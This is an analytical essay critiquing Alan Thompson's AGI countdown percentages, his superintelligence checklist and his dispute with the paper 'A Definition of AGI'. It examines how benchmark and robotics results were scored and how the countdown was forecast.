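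Thompson must have assigned the first percentages in hindsight. He gives 20% to the Transformer, the Google design behind today's language models, and dates the entry August 2017, about three years before he returned to AI. He dates GPT-3's 30% to November 2020 and justifies it by quoting Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, who said he thought GPT-3 was AGI. Leahy's claim would better support 100% than 30%. Thompson introduces Leahy as the creator of GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from February 2022, so he wrote at least that description 15 months or more after the entry's date. The eight points he added for Gato in May 2022 may be the first large increase he recorded at the time.

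### From 31% to 88%

Thompson raised the countdown from 30% to 31% in June 2021 because of AI-designed chips. Six large increases then accounted for 32 of the 57 points between 31% and 88%.

| Date | Model | Countdown | Thompson's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | DeepMind's Gato | 31 to 39% | One model for games, images, conversation and a robot arm |
| March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | 42 to 48% | Microsoft researchers called it an early, incomplete AGI |
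| December 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra | 56 to 61% | First above 90% on MMLU; handles text, images, audio and video |
| February 2024 | OpenAI's Sora | 66 to 70% | Generates video and can simulate the physical world, according to OpenAI |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | 76 to 81% | Full marks on ALPrompts; very high scores on MMLU and GPQA |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 84 to 88% | 87.7% on GPQA Diamond; 25.2% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics |

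Gato is the only one of the six that controlled a robot. Robots also account for few of the smaller steps, contributing six of the 40 points the countdown rose between GPT-4 and o3. DeepMind's RT-2 added two points. TidyBot, the humanoid Figure 01, a Boston Dynamics robot connected to ChatGPT, and a robot dog that learned to balance on a yoga ball added one each.

Thompson awarded many of the other 34 points for abilities that an average person doesn't have. By his figures, average humans score 34.5% on MMLU and experts 89.8%. GPT-4's 86.4% was already far above average, and Gemini Ultra's 90.04% was slightly above expert. By his own definitions, that gain is progress towards ASI, as is o3's result on FrontierMath, whose questions the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said he had no idea how to solve.

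Thompson also wrote that o1 had reached the ceiling of standardised testing. He compared its score of 78.3% on GPQA with a maximum of 74%, but that maximum is for GPQA Extended, while o1's score is for GPQA Diamond, a smaller and more carefully checked set of questions. Three months later o3 scored 87.7% on Diamond, so o1 had not reached the ceiling.

Other increases fit the definition better. In October 2024, Thompson added two points when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Office workers do this routinely, and earlier models couldn't.

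### The 50, 60 and 80% milestones

Thompson set conditions for three points on the scale and put "around" before each number. Readers can use these conditions to test the countdown's rise without relying on anyone else's idea of AGI.

The countdown's criterion for around 50% was that models be helpful, honest and harmless, with a focus on truthfulness. Thompson moved the countdown to 50% in June 2023 because of a Harvard method called inference-time intervention. The researchers looked for the parts of a model whose internal activity best predicted whether a statement was true. They then shifted that activity in the direction associated with true statements while the model wrote its answer. The work was relevant, but it offered a way to make models more truthful, not evidence that they had become so.

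Beside this milestone, Thompson quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted that hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) would be largely gone by 2025. In February 2025, Thompson logged results from PersonQA, a test designed to elicit hallucinations. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 30%, and o1's was 20%. He did not mark truthfulness as cleared until October 2026, when the countdown stood at 99%.

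The condition for 60% was an autonomous machine, backed by a language model, that could move and manipulate things. Thompson repeated this requirement in the GPT-4 entry, where he noted that language models were still not embodied. Nine months later he raised the countdown past 60% because of Gemini Ultra, which had no body. RT-2 had arguably met the condition in July 2023, since it used such a model to control a robot and succeeded in 62% of unseen scenarios on average. But Thompson left the countdown at 54% after RT-2, so on that reading the percentage barely depended on the milestone.

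At around 80%, a machine was to pass Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, which requires it to enter a strange house, find what it needs and make a cup of coffee from scratch. In January 2024 Thompson logged Figure 01 making coffee, which it had learned by watching humans, and kept the countdown at 64%. In September he wrote that NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, had entered a strange house, navigated the "available tools(?)" (his question mark) and made filter coffee. He identified this as Wozniak's test but filed it as an INFO entry with no percentage.

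Later that month, Thompson raised the countdown from 76% to 81% because of o1's answers to questions in text. His table of human abilities marks the coffee test as failed for both 2024 and 2025. That may be the better judgement, because the table requires the robot to act autonomously and his evidence for NEO was two videos, which can't show how often it would succeed in other kitchens. But if no robot had passed by the end of 2025, his milestone implies that the countdown should have been no more than about 80% at that point, rather than 96%.

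### Extrapolating the curve

In 2023, readers used the percentages to predict when the countdown would reach 100%. Dennis Xiloj gave them to GPT-4 twice, six months apart. Two others, who go by BeginningInfluence55 and SecretMan, drew their own charts.

| Forecast made | Source | Date predicted for 100% | Countdown at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | BeginningInfluence55, polynomial regression | October 2026 | 99% |
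| October 2023 | SecretMan | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

All four dates were too early, and the forecast based on the most data was the least accurate. In December 2023 alone, Thompson added five points for Gemini Ultra and three for FunSearch, a DeepMind system that used a language model to make a mathematical discovery. GPT-4's second predicted date was almost six months earlier than its first.

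Thompson was also too optimistic. In March 2023 he called AGI "months away". Two months later he predicted full AGI, including embodiment, in 2025. He said that Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, had matched this prediction, though he noted that Ngo's forecast was more about mental than physical performance.

The countdown rose more slowly than these forecasts required. It gained 38 points in the 18 months to December 2024, then 11 in the next 21 months, slowing from about two points a month to half a point. Physical skills made up much of what was left, and robots may have improved more slowly than language models. But Thompson had also already awarded 88 points, mostly for language, mathematics and images, leaving only 12 for robotics, the senses and learning from experience.

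In February 2025 Thompson gave two points to Helix, a model that controls Figure's humanoid robots. He remarked that Gato, which had earned eight points, had been doing some of the same things nearly three years earlier. The comparison suggests that he gave fewer points for similar advances as the countdown rose. The size of the steps is therefore poor evidence of how fast AI progressed or whether it later slowed.

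For the same reason, a curve through these numbers can at best predict what Thompson will write next. The countdown depends partly on AI progress, but also on how much the news impresses him and how he divides up the scale. He described AGI in 2023 as "an exponential development", and someone who expects accelerating progress may well award points at an accelerating rate. The early percentages he chose in hindsight also affected every fitted curve.

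The two forecasts for 2026 came within two points, but this is less accurate than it sounds because any date after mid-2025 would have come within six. A fitted curve also cannot show how long the last point will take, because Thompson has never defined how much progress a point represents.

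## 2025 and 2026: from 88% to 99%, the superintelligence checklist and the reception

The countdown stood at 88% at the start of 2025, and Thompson expected robots to complete it. In a February note on Meta's plans for humanoids, he wrote that it would reach 100% as soon as such a combination of multimodal models and humanoid bodies "comes to life". Later that month, he raised the countdown for the first time that year in response to Figure's Helix.

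| Date | Countdown | What Thompson credited |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 88 to 90% | Figure's Helix picks up household objects it has never seen |
| March 2025 | 91% | A paper written entirely by an AI system passes peer review |
| March 2025 | 92% | Google's Gemini Robotics follows instructions about unfamiliar objects |
| April 2025 | 94% | The humanoid NEO, from the company 1X, works autonomously in a home |
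| September 2025 | 95% | Gemini Robotics 1.5 transfers skills between different robots |
| November 2025 | 96% | Google's Nested Learning, a design for models that keep learning in use |
| January 2026 | 97% | Google and Boston Dynamics announce a partnership |
| July 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2 controls a whole humanoid |
| September 2026 | 99% | Figure's Helix 2.5 does housework in unfamiliar homes |

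For six of the nine steps, Thompson cites something a robot did, though the evidence varies a lot. For Gemini Robotics 2, he lists success rates by task. For NEO's two points, he gives a video and a remark by 1X's head of AI that the robot had become "a lot more reliable", but no success rate.

The other three steps are harder to justify. Most people can't write a publishable research paper, so the March 2025 point was for progress beyond the average human, and Thompson lists the same paper as a sign of superintelligence. Nested Learning does address an ordinary human ability, which is to keep learning. Most models stop learning when training ends, but Google's design keeps changing parts of itself during use. However, it was a research result, and in April 2026 Thompson added nothing to the countdown for a method from ByteDance and Peking University that had the same aim. He called that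 method a "stepping stone". He also added nothing for the coding company Cursor, which was already retraining a model on its users' reactions and releasing new versions as often as every five hours.

Thompson raised the countdown by a point to 97% when Google and Boston Dynamics said they aimed to put Gemini models into Atlas robots, before they had shown the result. He then left it unchanged for several robots that had already performed tasks. GENE-26.5 cooked for four minutes, working through more than 20 subtasks. T-Rex averaged 65% on 12 tasks that need a delicate touch, such as moving eggs, while the best earlier system managed 35%.

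### Why GPT-6 Astra moved nothing

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Thompson filed it as an INFO entry, reasoning that it advanced superhuman abilities in narrow areas, while further progress on the countdown required learning from experience, dexterity and the senses. He had said much the same about xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025.

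This follows from his definition, but o3 had earned four points largely for its scores on the same two tests. o3 would have earned few or none of those points under the rule he applied to Astra.

Thompson also added nothing to the countdown for a result that did compare a model with average people. SimpleBench is a set of trick questions about everyday situations, on which nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% in September 2026, and Thompson wrote that no public text-only benchmark remained on which average humans reliably beat the best models. A three-point lead over a baseline of only nine people is weak evidence that the model is better than the average person, but the result is still closer to what the countdown is supposed to measure than o3's mathematics results were.

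### Helix 2.5 and the last point

Thompson's other running list, *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024), reports that a humanoid running Figure's Helix 2.5 model tidied rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes from which Figure had collected no data. It succeeded 56% of the time, up from 9% before Figure pretrained the model on a large dataset of human behaviour. Thompson counted this as passing the coffee test and raised the countdown to 99%.

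None of those tasks is making coffee. Helix 2.5 worked in an unfamiliar house and an earlier robot, such as Figure 01, made coffee, but Wozniak's test requires a single machine to do both. Only combining the results of several machines would give a pass. Thompson had also credited NEO with the test two years earlier, without adding a point to the countdown.

The success rate is a bigger problem. In July, Thompson kept the furniture test open because Gemini Robotics 2 could screw in a light bulb only 36% of the time, which he judged to be below median human reliability. A robot that completes 56% of household chores in unfamiliar homes is also below that level. That is a large improvement from 9%, but by the standard he used in July, the coffee test should have stayed open as well.

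To reach the last percentage point, a robot must assemble IKEA furniture as reliably as an average person, and machines must sense temperature and texture. Thompson treats both requirements as still open in his notes from November 2026, but he ticks both for 2026 in his table of human abilities on the same page. If the table is right, the countdown should read 100%. He last updated the page on 11 November and did not resolve the contradiction.

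The furniture test may be a long way off even for robots that do well at its separate motions. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time. If a bookcase needed 20 insertions, a robot with that success rate would get them all right about one time in nine, unless it could notice and fix its mistakes.

It is also unclear why these abilities should be worth only one percentage point. The table has 15 rows, from speaking two languages to detecting flavours. With the furniture and touch rows still unmet, a machine could meet at most 13 of the 15, or 87%. Weighting every row equally is arbitrary, but nobody can check the 99% without published weights.

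### The dispute over *A Definition of AGI*

In October 2025, with the countdown at 95%, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which groups mental abilities by how people's scores on different tests vary together. The test covers ten domains, each worth up to ten points, and uses tasks adapted from human tests.

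| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Thompson published a reply on 16 October. He gives GPT-5's score as 58%, as does *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), so both figures probably come from an earlier version of the paper. He compares these scores with his own 48% for GPT-4 and 88% for o3, a model he considers comparable to the one behind GPT-5's reasoning mode.

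Hendrycks and colleagues score one model at a time, while the countdown tracks the whole field. Its 88% was the running total on the day Thompson added o3, and it included points for robots that o3 had nothing to do with, so it was not a score for o3, let alone GPT-5.

Thompson complains that the paper raises the standard for AGI from the median human to an expert. He is right that a well-educated adult is above the median. But Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly rule out a superhuman combination of everyone's expertise, and many of their tasks are simple, such as recalling the gist of a story. The higher standard also explains very few of the 43 points GPT-5 lost. Only one came from knowledge, reading and writing, or mathematics, where education should matter most. It lost ten because it cannot store new long-term memories, which an average person does every day. Thompson also claims that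 AGI has always meant median ability, but he gave the expert definition himself in an interview that year.

He also calls CHC theory controversial, citing critics who want to annul the "marriage" of the models behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and refer readers to scholarly discussions of its limitations. Thompson particularly criticises Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the paper who regards *g*, the general factor in intelligence, as a statistical artefact. McGrew's view hardly affects the score, because adding up ten domains doesn't require a general factor. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all major individually administered intelligence tests now follow CHC explicitly or implicitly. Thompson himself appeals to such tests when he argues that intelligence needs a body.

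The equal weights are easier to criticize. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points, and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. If Reynolds is right, GPT-5's score of 57% may be too high, the opposite of Thompson's complaint.

Thompson's best objection is that the paper leaves out the body. Hendrycks and colleagues did this deliberately, to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". That is reasonable for comparing language models, but CHC theory is broader. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from McGrew's work and notes that Hendrycks's paper excludes six physical or sensory ones. The list includes smell, touch and movement, so Thompson could have used the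 theory he rejects to support his own requirement for a body.

Other researchers give the body even more weight than he does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score in which sensory and motor ability counts for half:

$$G = 0.5 \times \text{average cognitive score} + 0.5 \times \text{sensorimotor score}$$

A model with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50%. This supports Thompson's case for embodiment, but not his figure of 88%, which he gave when robots had scored only a small part of the total.

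Finally, he accuses the paper of bias because its authors include a long-time AI critic from New York University, evidently Gary Marcus. Marcus is one of 33 authors, and another is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Bias could still have affected which tasks they chose or how they marked the answers, but Thompson doesn't identify a task or mark he thinks is wrong.

### The superintelligence checklist

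Thompson published his checklist for artificial superintelligence in November 2024. It has 50 items in three phases: early discoveries, changes to government and the economy, and changes to the physical world. The items range from a first major new mathematical proof to universal basic income, a billion humanoid robots in homes and faster-than-light travel. Thompson marks each as not achieved, partially achieved or achieved.

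In the letter that introduces the list, Thompson calls the items the first 50 things he is looking forward to. A machine could outperform every human expert and never complete the list, because many items depend on politics as much as on intelligence, and faster-than-light travel contradicts known physics.

On 10 May 2026, Thompson gave the tally in his newsletter as 0/50 and expected no movement until after AGI. Two weeks later he raised it to 2/50, with the AGI countdown still at 97%. An internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that a rescaled square grid was essentially the best arrangement. The model constructed arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a small positive constant, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

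Thompson marked two items, the first major proof (#4) and the first major conjecture resolved (#5), as achieved for this one result. Both marks are reasonable because outside mathematicians verified the proof and Timothy Gowers called it a milestone. Thompson then stopped tracking mathematics on the list, and in August he described the field as a solved problem. The tally was still 2/50.

The marks for partial progress are much looser. By mid-November, 36 other items had at least one, and only 12 had none. Thompson explains that a mark can stand for a funded programme or enabling work and does not mean an item is nearly complete. Eight of the 36 have marks only because of the Genesis Mission, an American government programme for AI in science, including terraforming a planet and engineering a new state of matter.

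Some of the other evidence has little to do with the checklist item it is meant to support. Thompson counts a new coolant as progress towards adding an element to the periodic table, though a coolant is not an element. He counts two planet candidates, which were found with Claude and are more than 100 light-years away, as progress towards colonising another planet. The only entry for the first region with a universal basic income is his own submission to a royal commission in South Australia, in which he recommends making employment optional.

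Item 6, the "first new discovery", remains only partially achieved, although the same page has a table of 32 discoveries that AI models made in 2025. This may be because the item requires a new theoretical concept. By that standard, the November 2026 entry, which reported that 48 AI agents had found an unrecorded Maya site in laser scans of the Mexican jungle, didn't belong under the item either. Thompson withdrew the claim on 11 November because researchers had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper that the agents missed. He left the entry up with a warning and an explanation, which is better practice than his unmarked edits to the countdown.

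Thompson has a separate test for superintelligence, which requires a model to score above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam and above 90% on GPQA. Claude Opus 4.6 became the first to pass in February 2026. Thompson says in a footnote that the ceiling on GPQA is 80%, so his test requires a score that he considers impossible. The countdown to AGI stood at 97% that month, so by his labels an early superintelligence arrived before a machine as capable as the average person. This can only happen because his AGI test requires a body and his superintelligence test consists of written exams.

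### Reception and standing as a forecast

Few people have published a serious assessment of the countdown. The endorsements that Thompson collects on the countdown's page are for his other work, such as the GPT-5 report, his charts and the Models Table. In *The Memo*, he quotes a chief executive who recommends the newsletter for its "rich, thought out" insight, and claims, citing an unnamed source, that senior people at the White House use it. Readers can find the news and data useful without accepting that AI is 99% of the way to AGI. Those who extrapolated the percentages in 2023 accepted them and asked only when they would reach 100. One newsletter wrongly called Thompson a former OpenAI safety researcher, a job that doesn't appear in his own biography.

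The percentage may have received little scrutiny partly because it is so hard to test. By contrast, a forecast that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, under an agreed definition, can be scored. One common method, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This forecast would score 0.49 if AGI arrived in time and 0.09 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster's average score over many forecasts shows how far to trust their probabilities.

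The countdown has no such score because its 99% is a share of progress rather than a probability, and it has no date attached. AGI could arrive next month or in 2040 without proving it wrong. Thompson did make a dated prediction, that full AGI would arrive in 2025, and by his own count it failed.

The best defence of the countdown is that it is a public log. Thompson dates his entries, gives reasons and usually links to the evidence, so anyone can compare the o3 entry with the one for GPT-6 Astra and see that the rule changed. He has also kept his requirement that AGI have a body, even when it would have been easy to drop. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", and NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition or a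 test. Thompson had both, and he left his number unchanged after the release. Earlier in the year he had recorded similar declarations by Huang and by Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term AGI, without adding a point for either.

A named test is only useful if its conditions are fixed before anyone tries to pass it. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The furniture test is even more open to interpretation. Thompson could make the last percentage point testable by specifying the furniture, the number of attempts and the pass rate in advance.
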